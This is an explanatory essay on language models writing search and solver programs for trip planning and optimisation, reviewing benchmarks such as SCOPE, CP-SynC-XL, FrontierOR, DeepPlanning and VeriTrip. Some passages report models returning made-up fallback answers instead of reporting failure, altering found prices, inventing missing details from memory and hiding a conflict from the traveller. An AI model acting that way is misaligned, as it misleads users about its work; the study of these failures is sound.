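If a program returns a trip that costs €900, a solver can use a reference model of the constraints to search for a valid trip that costs less. If the solver proves that none exists, the €900 trip is the cheapest. The reference model can also test a claim that no plan exists. But a company that already has such a model hardly needs a language model to write another program, and could use the language model just to fill in the values.

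If there is no reference model, a person can check the constraints by reading them before the search begins. The flight from Split to Manchester is easy to find in a list of four flights, but much harder to spot among the 72 one-way entries for the ten-city trip. To check only the returned plan, the person can look up the nine flights it uses.

Missing conditions are harder to notice. A reader who checks the code line by line may find every line correct and still miss the forgotten rule about pets. It is safer to go through the request sentence by sentence and look for the matching line of code.

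Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues propose a way to reduce this work for lawyers, but have not tested it. The solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, and the lawyer would only decide whether to accept them. For the Split trip, a traveller would similarly check only whether a flight from Split to Manchester exists, which takes a minute.

However, people do not always agree on what a text implies. In the contract study, two annotators following written guidelines gave the same answer for 81% of the examples. Most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed from the clause or needed an additional assumption. Similarly, a traveller who asks for a hotel "near the station" hasn't given a maximum distance, and only the traveller can supply it.

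## When exhaustive search stops being exhaustive

A program can encode every condition correctly and still never finish. Code makes each check fast, but it does not slow the growth in the number of candidate plans. To answer in a reasonable time, a program usually has to skip most of them. This is safe if the skipped plans are certain to be invalid or no better than those that remain. Otherwise, the program may miss the best plan, or miss every valid plan and wrongly report that the trip is impossible.

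### The arithmetic of enumeration

Suppose a program checks a million city orders per second, which is fast for plain Python.

| Cities | Possible orders | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 4 seconds |
| 12 | 479 million | 8 minutes |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 15 days |
| 20 | 2.4 quintillion | 77,000 years |

A faster computer helps little. One 100 times faster would check every order of 15 cities in under four hours but need 41 days for 17, because the two extra cities multiply the number of orders by 16 × 17 = 272.

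TravelPlanner trips have at most three cities but many choices in each. The rules, as Goh and colleagues wrote them out, require one hotel, one attraction and three different restaurants for every city stay. If each city has, for example, 20 hotels, 20 attractions and 30 restaurants, there are 4,060 ways to choose the three restaurants, so each city has 20 × 20 × 4,060 combinations, or about 1.6 million.

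- A trip to one city, with a journey each way, has about 162 million candidate plans. The program would check them in under three minutes.
- A trip to three cities in a fixed order, with four journeys, has about 4 × 10²² candidate plans. Checking them would take more than a billion years.

### Safe and unsafe cuts

Almost none of that work is necessary, because the hotel in one city affects the restaurants in another only through the budget. If any valid plan will do, the program can first discard the hotels that break a rule and then take the cheapest remaining option for each part of the trip. If that total is over budget, no valid plan exists. The program checks only 250 options, 70 in each city and 10 for each journey. Rules that link several choices, such as the ban on combining flights with the traveller's own car, add some work, but far less than listing every plan.

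Early pruning helps just as much with the ten-city trip that Goh and colleagues used to build their program. A program can add one city at a time and drop a partial trip as soon as it needs a flight that doesn't exist or misses a fixed date. Adding more cities can't fix either problem, so the program loses no valid plan. For this trip, it rules out all but one of the 3.6 million orders after trying only 205 ways of adding a city.

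A cut is unsafe when it can remove a plan that might have worked. The two versions below look for a cheap hotel that accepts dogs, and differ only in the order of the steps:

```python
# Safe: remove unsuitable hotels, then take the cheapest
allowed = [h for h in hotels if h["dogs"]]
choice = min(allowed, key=lambda h: h["price"], default=None)

# Unsafe: keep the five cheapest, then remove unsuitable ones
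cheapest = sorted(hotels, key=lambda h: h["price"])[:5]
choice = next((h for h in cheapest if h["dogs"]), None)
```

If the five cheapest hotels all ban dogs, the second version finds nothing, even when the sixth would have met every constraint. The search is no longer complete, although every condition in it is correct.

Safe cuts delay the growth in combinations but do not always remove it. Suppose a traveller wants the cheapest route through 15 cities, with direct flights between all of them and no fixed dates. For each set of cities visited and each possible last city in that set, the program needs to keep only the cheapest route, because the rest of the trip costs the same however it began. That leaves at most 15 × 2¹⁵ = 491,520 routes to store, instead of 1.3 trillion orders to check. But this number more than doubles with each extra city and reaches 32 billion at 30 cities.

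### SCOPE's sample of 100,000 plans

When Goh and colleagues removed SCOPE's optimization stage, its TravelPlanner program no longer filtered and pruned the travel data before combining it. The program tried a random sample of at most 100,000 candidates, which missed many valid plans, and GPT-4o's success rate fell from 93.1% to 53.6%.

Whether a random sample contains a valid plan depends on how common valid plans are. If one candidate in 10,000 is valid, a sample of 100,000 will almost certainly include one. If one in a million is valid, the chance is only about 10%. Sampling is therefore least reliable on tightly constrained requests, where a traveller most needs help. The sampling program still solved more requests than GPT-4o did with chain-of-thought (31.5%), so valid plans are probably common for many TravelPlanner requests.

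However large the sample, it cannot show that no plan exists.

### Asking models for faster search

Programs in CP-SynC-XL also failed most often by running out of time, for every model and kind of program that Wang, Song and colleagues tested. The reference solver had solved all of these instances within the programs' 256-second limit, so better programs could have solved them too.

To get faster programs, Wang, Song and colleagues repeated the whole experiment, this time also asking the model for efficiency. In the prompt they suggested heuristics, here meaning techniques that speed up a search, sometimes by giving up a guarantee. These included better pruning and random restarts for plain Python, and tighter bounds and extra constraints for the solver-based programs. The table shows how the share of correctly solved instances changed, in percentage points.

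| Program | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | −0.4 | +3.4 | +0.4 |
| Python with OR-Tools | +0.9 | +0.6 | −7.4 |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | +1.9 | −3.6 | −3.1 |

The two stronger models gained or lost a little, while DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest, mostly lost. The share of instances its plain Python programs answered rose by 9 percentage points, but the share they answered correctly rose by only 0.4 points, so nearly all the extra answers were wrong.

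The programs did not become much faster either. The paper's abstract gives median speed-ups of 1.03 to 1.12 times, so a search that took a minute would still take at least 53 seconds. In the detailed results, the median is about 1.0 for both kinds of Python program, meaning no typical gain. Between 40% and 63% of the instances solved under both prompts ran more slowly with the new one, though about half would be slower by chance if the prompt made no difference.

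Wang, Song and colleagues then looked in the code for patterns that could explain the losses. They found six. The most instructive are unproven bounds, incomplete searches and redundant constraints. Their automatic checks detect a pattern but do not prove that it caused a program's failure.

### Unproven bounds

A bound is a limit on a value, such as the lowest possible cost of a trip. A correct bound lets a solver skip candidates safely, while a wrong one can remove every valid solution. In one problem, the task was to cover a bus timetable with as few driver shifts as possible, and the input included a lower bound on the number of shifts. GPT-5.3-Codex's first program used the bound correctly, but its faster version assumed that the bound was the answer. In simplified MiniZinc, the change looks like this:

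```
% Original: find the smallest number of shifts
constraint shifts >= lower_bound;
solve minimize shifts;

% Faster version: assume the lower bound is achievable
constraint shifts = lower_bound;
solve satisfy;
```

Accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. Knowing that no trip costs less than €600 does not mean that a €600 trip exists.

This mistake appeared in only two programs, both by GPT-5.3-Codex. Other hand-derived bounds and similar devices appeared in 13.5% of the faster OR-Tools programs. On problems where a model used them, accuracy rose by 2.8 points for GPT-5.3-Codex and fell by 6.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Wang, Song and colleagues explain that GPT-5.3-Codex's bounds were usually correct, while DeepSeek's were more often guesses. But each of these accuracy changes is based on fewer than 20 problems.

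The main example of a bad bound is also doubtful. In a printing problem, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a new program that limited each design's surplus to the total number of spare copies. This bound is valid if every order must be met, because the other designs need at least as many copies as were ordered. Accuracy still fell from 100% to 43%, so something else in the program must have caused the loss. The program also replaced the solver's own optimization with a series of separate searches, which may have taken too long.

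### Silent loss of completeness

A model writing plain Python can speed up a search by no longer trying everything. A trip planner might do it like this:

```python
from random import sample

def find_trip(cities, is_valid):
    for _ in range(100_000):
        order = sample(cities, len(cities))
        if is_valid(order):
            return order
    return None        # not found, which is not the same as impossible
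```

For a ten-city trip with one valid order, this function has a 2.7% chance of finding it. Otherwise, it returns `None`, as a complete search would for an impossible trip.

Wang, Song and colleagues found incomplete methods of this kind in 16.2% of the faster Python programs. The largest drop in accuracy, from 83% to 9%, was on the anti-magic square, a number puzzle in which the sums of the rows, columns and diagonals must be different consecutive numbers. GPT-5.3-Codex's original program tried every arrangement of small squares and searched larger ones at random. The faster version dropped the complete search and concentrated on cells in lines with unsuitable sums. This approach can get stuck on an arrangement that no small change improves.

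Some programs returned a made-up answer instead of reporting the failure, even when the prompt asked only for correctness. In a puzzle about fitting small squares into a large one, GPT-5.3-Codex's program placed all the small squares in the same corner if the puzzle was large or the search reached its limit. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a similar fallback for a chess puzzle, with a comment that it would "hope for the best". For a trip, the equivalent would be returning the cities in the order the traveller listed them.

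A program can report whether it found a plan, proved that none exists, or stopped early, so that an unfinished search isn't mistaken for proof that there is no plan. CP-SAT already reports these outcomes separately, but the code a language model writes around it can still discard that information.

### Redundant constraints

A redundant constraint follows from the others, so it removes no solutions. It can still help, because the solver may use it to eliminate values sooner. Extra constraints cause trouble when they make the problem too large or turn out not to be redundant. Here are two possible additions to the MiniZinc program for the Madrid trip:

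```
constraint M <= 4;    % redundant: a four-day stay must start by day 4
constraint M < T;     % assumes that a trip and its reverse are equivalent
```

The first line is always safe for this seven-day trip. The second is safe if no dates are fixed, because reversing a valid trip gives another valid trip. It is also safe when the Tallinn workshop is on days 6–7. But if the workshop is on days 1–2, the only valid plan starts in Tallinn, and the second line removes it.

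Wang, Song and colleagues found a lot of extra code in 29.1% of the faster MiniZinc programs. Accuracy rose by at least five percentage points on about a quarter of the affected problems and fell by at least five on slightly fewer. In the worst case, a puzzle about joining pairs of points on a grid, GPT-5.3-Codex's program grew from 40 lines to 156 and accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. On four of the six instances, the expanded problem was too large for CP-SAT to load in time.

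GPT-5.3-Codex did better when it used MiniZinc's built-in constraints. Five of its programs used a built-in constraint that makes a set of steps form a single closed route. Their median speed-up was 5.5 times, with no loss of accuracy. Solver developers have already tested how such constraints prune the search, so the model has less to get wrong.

Comparing a faster program with the original on small instances would catch many of these mistakes, but not all of them, because an extra constraint can be harmless on small instances and wrong on larger ones, as in Manrique and Szeider's example.

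### Industrial problems

*FrontierOR* tests models on problems too large to solve by using a solver in a straightforward way. Its 180 tasks come from published research on subjects such as delivery routes, factory schedules and power plants. A typical large instance has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints. The model's program is compared with Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, which uses a formulation that specialists checked. Each gets one processor core and one hour.

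Even Gurobi could not finish many of these searches. In 471 of the 900 reference runs, it found a valid solution but did not prove it optimal. The typical gap between that solution and the best proven bound was 24.3%. For a trip, that gap would mean finding a plan for €1,000 and proving only that no plan costs less than €757.

The table shows results for some of the 12 models tested. Each model wrote its program without feedback on the quality of its solutions. The second column gives the percentage of large instances with a valid solution. The third also requires a result no more than 1% worse than Gurobi's, and the fourth also requires a running time no longer than Gurobi's. The last column applies all these requirements to a subset of 50 hard tasks.

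| Model | Valid | Within 1% | Also as fast | Also as fast, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69 | 60 | 39 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 44 | 30 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 42 | 26 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 47 | 38 | 25 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34 | 29 | 22 | 9 |

Claude Fable 5 did best, matching Gurobi in both quality and speed on 39% of instances. On another 21%, its program found a good enough solution but took longer, which may not matter to a company that plans overnight. It scored higher on the hard tasks because Gurobi used nearly the whole hour on most of them, so a program that matched Gurobi's quality within the hour was usually fast enough too.

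Specialists' methods did better than the models' first attempts. The researchers rebuilt these methods from the original papers, and the rebuilt versions matched Gurobi in quality and speed on 63% of all instances and 67% of the hard ones. Some of them may be weaker than the originals, which used other programming languages or special software.

In a second experiment, GPT-5.6-Sol revised the strongest model's programs for the hard tasks, using feedback on broken constraints, solution quality and running time. It could test 20 versions of each program on one instance, and the researchers then scored the chosen version on four others. With the best of three systems for organizing the revisions, the share of results that matched Gurobi rose from 51% to 78%. GPT-5.6-Sol's first attempts at these tasks had reached only 9%, so the feedback and the better starting programs probably mattered more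 than its skill at writing algorithms from scratch.

Some of the improvement did not carry over to new data. The programs reached 98% on the instance used for testing, but on 7 of the 50 tasks the revised program did worse than the original on the other instances. Another system's program for a cutting problem passed its test but ran out of time on all four new instances.

### When a heuristic is the right choice

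*FrontierOR* seems to contradict the advice of Wang, Song and colleagues to leave search techniques to the solver. The stronger models it tested more often wrote heuristics or combined them with a solver, while the weakest, LLaMA-4-Maverick, almost always just called Gurobi. This does not prove that the heuristics caused the better results, since stronger models also make fewer other mistakes. The two studies also used problems of very different difficulty. The reference solver could settle every instance in CP-SynC-XL, so a good formalization was enough, whereas more than half of the reference runs in *FrontierOR* could not finish in an hour, which left much more room for heuristics to help.

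A better formulation can also make a heuristic unnecessary. One *FrontierOR* task is to pack items into as few bins as possible. GPT-5.3-Codex's program assigned each item to a bin and took 306 seconds to reach a solution with 53 bins. GPT-5.6-Sol's program chose among sets of items that fit together in one bin, generated new sets only when they could improve the result, and also reached 53 bins in under seven seconds. Gurobi took 162 seconds with the reference formulation.

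When no formulation is fast enough, a heuristic can give the solver a good start. In another task, a traveller collects as many prizes as possible from 500 places within a time limit. Claude Opus 4.6 used only heuristics, and its routes collected 7% to 20% less than Gurobi's. Claude Fable 5 used a heuristic to find a first route, then had Gurobi improve it. Its result was within 0.01% of the reference on all five instances. Both programs ran for about an hour.

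A program that uses a heuristic can still check each plan and return only valid ones, but it may miss valid plans and cannot prove that no better plan exists. If it finds nothing, the traveller cannot tell whether to give up the trip or keep searching. If it finds a plan for €1,000, a solver can still provide a lower bound on the price. If that bound is €757, the traveller knows that more searching could save at most €243.

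## Whether a solver built once holds for new requests

When a travel company uses one search program for every customer, all requests benefit if the program is correct, but a fault can cause failures on every request that relies on the faulty part. A model that reasons in text starts afresh each time, so its mistakes are more scattered.

### Shared faults and scattered errors

Suppose a model reasoning in text has a 10% chance of getting each request wrong, independently of the others. Over 1,000 requests, about 100 plans will fail, and almost always between 70 and 130. Now suppose the model instead writes one program for all 1,000 requests, with a 10% chance of a fault that ruins every plan. The average is still 100 failures, but there is a 90% chance that no plan fails and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do.

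Most faults affect only some requests. The table assumes that a fault ruins the plan for every request it affects, and that someone checks 20 plans chosen at random.

| Requests the fault applies to | Failures per 1,000 | Chance that 20 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100% |
| One in ten | 100 | 88% |
| One in a hundred | 10 | 18% |

A solver fault that ruins every plan is easy to find, but one in a rarely used condition can go unnoticed for a long time. Once someone finds the fault, a single correction removes it from every later plan. By contrast, checking 20 of 100 plans written in text would turn up about two bad ones, and correcting those would not improve the other 98.

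Errors in text reasoning can also have a common cause, since a model that misunderstands a phrase may do so every time it appears. Requests that share a program may also share the example that the model follows to translate them, as they do in SCOPE. That example seems to have led GPT-4o to add a nonexistent flight from Split to Manchester, so it could cause the same mistake in any other request with a one-way flight.

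### SCOPE's coverage test

Goh and colleagues tested what happens when the example used to build a solver leaves out a type of condition. They took two trip-planning examples and removed the flight connections from one and the fixed days from the other. GPT-4o then built one solver from each example alone and a third from both.

| Example used to build the program | Trips solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No flight connections | 28.1 |
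| No fixed days | 74.4 |
| Both examples together | 87.1 |

On the 800 trips in the test, these percentages correspond to 225, 595 and 697 correct plans. Leaving out the flights reduced the number of correct plans by 472, and leaving out the fixed days reduced it by 102. A program that ignores flights can still return the right order by luck, or because the fixed days rule out all the others. The flight list seems to have determined the order more often than the fixed days did.

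The program built from the two incomplete examples did exactly as well as the one built from a single complete example. Each supplied what the other lacked, so no single example has to contain every condition. But the program has no field for a condition that appears in neither example. SCOPE's trip program, for instance, has a field for days when the traveller must be in a city but none for days to avoid one. If a traveller asks to stay out of Munich during a festival, the model might drop the request or, worse, enter the festival as a date to attend.

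Collecting an example of every condition in advance is hard. Blocksworld has only four actions, but the 100 sentences that Huang and colleagues used to add conditions to it fell into 23 families of similar conditions, and a travel agency would encounter many more.

Goh and colleagues report one score for each set of examples and don't mention building the solver more than once. The AutoToS trials showed that programs by the same model can vary a lot between attempts, so part of the gap between 28.1% and 74.4% could come from one unusually bad program. The general result is still plausible, because a program cannot reliably enforce a condition it does not contain.

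### The eight rules supplied for TravelPlanner

The eight written rules that Goh and colleagues gave every method on TravelPlanner fall into three groups:

| Subject | Rules |
|---|---|
| Shape of the trip | Travel between cities happens on odd-numbered days. Each city stay has one accommodation for two consecutive days, one attraction and three different restaurants. |
| Group size and cost | Flights cost a fixed amount per ticket. A group can book several rooms of the same type. A car holds five people and a taxi four, and larger groups book more vehicles. |
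| Forbidden choices | The trip cannot repeat a restaurant, combine self-driving with flights or taxis, or include an accommodation whose minimum stay is too long. |

They did this for fairness, since methods that had to guess these conventions could produce different plans. That is a good reason to give every method the same rules, but the rules also make the task easier in two ways.

First, the model no longer has to work out what a sensible trip requires. The three forbidden choices are among the eight commonsense constraints that the benchmark leaves unstated by design. Second, the rules leave fewer plans to consider. A seven-day trip has six nights, which a traveller could divide among three cities in ten ways with at least one night in each. The rules allow only one of these, two nights in each city.

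The rules also weaken one of the paper's reasons for leaving out other systems. Goh and colleagues excluded LLMFP, which writes code for the solver Z3, because it needs a clearly specified task, and they meant their tasks to make the model infer unstated conditions. The model does have to infer the travel-day rule in Natural Plan, but on TravelPlanner the eight rules supply much of the specification that LLMFP would need.

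Writing such rules is reasonable for a company that plans thousands of similar trips, but someone has to know the rules before they can be written. It is also easy to write a rule incorrectly. As printed, one of the eight is that a group may need several rooms when the room's capacity *exceeds* the number of travellers, which is presumably the wrong way round.

### Requests that do not fit the program

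Goh and colleagues acknowledge that SCOPE's programs work in only one domain and that the system does not explicitly handle "domain drift", their term for a request that the existing structure cannot fully express. They leave detecting such requests and automatically rebuilding the program to future work.

The trip program printed in the paper has several limits of this kind. It tries every possible order of the cities, with each city appearing exactly once. Suppose a traveller wants to see Madrid and Tallinn, and every flight between them goes through Dublin. A trip that starts and ends in Dublin would include Dublin three times (at the start, in the middle and at the end). The program cannot represent such a trip, so it would find no plan even though there is an obvious one.

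A trip with no valid plan causes a different problem. GPT-4o wrote the filter function on the stated assumption that at least one valid plan exists. If none does, the function returns nothing, and the program crashes when the next function tries to count the cities in the missing plan, unless other code handles that case. The example used to build the solver had a solution, so it could not reveal this problem.

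Some leftovers from the example are harmless. For instance, the function that writes out the answer would use the phrase "European cities" even for a tour of Japan.

### DeepPlanning: gathering the facts first

SCOPE's requests came with all the flights, dates and records, but in practice a planner often has to find them. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that must search a database, notice unstated problems and then produce a complete plan. The benchmark has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. Each travel task comes with nine search tools and a database averaging about 7,700 records.

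The answer to a travel task has to be a schedule accurate to the minute, with a cost for each item. The sample plan for a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing has 28 timed entries, including train journeys, taxi rides, meals and museum visits. A shopping task requires a basket of products that meets the user's wishes, often at the lowest total price after coupons.

To create a task, the researchers started from a basic trip or set of products and added personal wishes, such as a flight after 7:00 a.m. They then added obstacles that an agent can discover only by searching, such as an attraction that is closed that day or a flight with too few seats. Finally, they adjusted the data to leave exactly one best solution.

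The table shows results for some of the reasoning models, averaged over four runs. Each trip was checked for errors in eight commonsense areas, such as opening hours and cost calculations, and the commonsense score is the average share of areas without errors. "All wishes met" is the percentage of trips that satisfied every personal wish. A trip is fully correct only if it passes every check.

| Model | Commonsense score | All wishes met | Fully correct trips | Fully correct baskets |
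|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5 | 83.3 | 35.0 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3 | 70.9 | 22.7 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 65.9 | 18.9 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 11.3 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1 | 57.7 | 5.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 42.0 | 3.2 | 30.8 |

GPT-5 had solved 91.5% of the TravelPlanner requests by reasoning in text when given the records and the eight rules, but here it got fewer than one trip in five completely right.

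Only 35.0% of GPT-5.2's trips were fully correct. If it independently passed each of the eight areas 88.5% of the time and met the wishes 83.3% of the time, the rate would be similar, at 31%.

Newer models have done much better. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.5% of the trips fully right on the leaderboard that Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team behind the benchmark, updated in March. Its commonsense score (86.1) and its share of trips with all wishes met (80.3%) were slightly below GPT-5.2's, so its errors must have been concentrated in fewer trips. It also got 56.2% of the shopping baskets right, but that figure is not exactly comparable with the paper's because the team has since corrected some of the shopping answers.

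Zhang, Jiang and colleagues labelled the errors in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping. A run could contain several errors. The most common errors, 101 in travel and 52 in shopping, were failures to make the whole plan fit together, such as overlapping activities or a poor combination of coupons. The next most common were missed unstated conditions, with 86 in travel and 21 in shopping. For example, the agent tried to book four people on a flight with two seats left. It also skipped necessary searches, particularly for travel times within a city, and sometimes changed a fact after finding it, such as by recording a price of ¥100 as ¥150.

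### VeriTrip: gathering facts from web pages

DeepPlanning's search tools return tidy records. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of them with 8,210 saved web documents and 4,146 images about 15 cities in China and the United States. The documents include outdated or contradictory advice. Each of the 228 requests also contains a photo, often cropped, of a place the traveller wants to visit, and the agent has to work out where it is.

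The researchers extracted the facts from the documents into a hidden database and checked each flight number, time, price and name in the agent's plan against it. The table shows the percentage of correct facts and the percentage of plans that met the traveller's preferences, for the simplest and the most complex requests.

| Model | Correct facts, simple | Correct facts, complex | Preferences met, simple | Preferences met, complex |
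|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.8 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 58.1 | 44.6 |
| o3 | 46.8 | 53.4 | 55.4 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 51.4 | 45.2 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.0 | 49.1 | 52.6 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.8 | 44.9 | 48.5 | 22.4 |

Even the best model got almost a third of the facts wrong. Only 49% to 77% of answers, depending on the model and difficulty, were in the required format, so many failed before anyone could check their facts. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

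Xu and colleagues suggest that complex requests make agents search more, which improves factual accuracy but leaves less capacity for the traveller's preferences. A simpler explanation for the preference scores may be that complex requests contain more preferences, two to eight compared with one to four in simple requests. A model that met each preference 80% of the time would meet all of them in 64% of plans with two preferences and 33% of plans with five, without any loss of capacity. The amount of searching doesn't explain factual accuracy well either. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made six to eight tool calls per request and was among the most accurate, while Qwen3-VL made 19 to 29 and got fewer than half of the facts right.

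Wrong transport numbers and departure times were common. When a search failed, agents often supplied the missing details from memory instead of searching again. In one case, Qwen-VL-Max found a train for the wrong date and put it in the plan anyway. In another, a request for a trip to Boston included a photo of the Griffith Observatory, which is in Los Angeles. The model sent the traveller to an observation deck in Boston without mentioning the conflict.

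### Which of these errors code could prevent

Neither study compared its agents with model-written search programs, so the following is a judgment based on the types of error.

| Error | Could code prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Overlapping activities, wrong totals, too few seats | Yes, if the program has the times, prices and seat counts |
| A basket that is not the cheapest | Yes, by comparing every combination or using a solver |
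| A price that changes between search and plan | Yes, if the program reads it directly from the search result |
| A train on the wrong date | Yes, if the date is recorded with the train |
| A travel time that nobody looked up | Partly, because the program can refuse to plan without it |
| An outdated opening time on a web page | Only if another source has the right one |
| The wrong place identified from a photo | No |

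Most of the errors in DeepPlanning's largest group are in the first two rows. Its tasks also share the same tools and record formats, which suits a reusable program. VeriTrip is less suitable because a model has to extract facts from the pages for every request. If it gets the train times wrong, even a perfect search returns an impossible trip.

### Ways to handle new requests

The most direct remedy is to build the program from more examples. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) describes a system that builds a reusable planner from one scene and tests it on that scene and up to three artificial variants. Such variants are easy to make and can expose a program that works only for the original numbers. But if they follow the same rules as the original, they can't reveal that the program is missing a rule, because that takes an example that includes the missing rule.

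The system also allows for slightly wrong inputs. It warns the model that errors in measuring the scene can make a plan fail, and it gives higher scores to plans with more room for error. A trip planner could do the same by adding a few minutes to each journey. In the San Francisco meeting task, o3 entered some travel times one to three minutes too short, so five extra minutes per journey would have covered all of these errors.

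When a request contains a new type of condition, the model could rebuild the program. The model calls may cost less than a dollar, so the harder part is noticing that the old program is inadequate. One option is to add a field for anything the model could not translate:

```python
request = {
    "combinations": {"cities": ["Madrid", "Dublin", "Tallinn"]},  # and so on
    "constraints": {"specific_days": {"Tallinn": [6, 7]}},
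    "not_covered": ["no flights before 9 a.m."],
}

if request["not_covered"]:
    rebuild_or_ask(request["not_covered"])
```

This would catch a condition the model recognizes as new, but not one it forces into the wrong field. A rebuilt program is also hard to test, because SCOPE checks its program against a known answer, and a customer with an unusual request doesn't have one. The company can at least run the new program on its old examples to check that they still work.

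If the difficulty is a vague wish, the system can ask the traveller. "About €2,000" becomes a usable constraint once the traveller says that €2,150 would be acceptable. VeriTrip's scoring also needs such a margin, which the paper gives as 50% in one place and 10% in another. Neither benchmark lets the agent ask the user questions, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues list multi-turn conversations as future work. The benchmark scores therefore don't show how many failures a question would have prevented. If the system asks too many questions, travellers will prefer to plan the trip themselves.

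Some wishes remain hard to turn into numbers even after the model asks the traveller about them. For these, the program could return 20 valid trips instead of one, and the model could compare them in text and recommend the most relaxed. Every trip would satisfy the coded conditions, so a poor choice could make the trip less comfortable but could not exceed the budget. The 20 trips would have to differ in ways that matter, because a program that returns the first 20 it finds may offer the same hectic route with 20 different restaurants.
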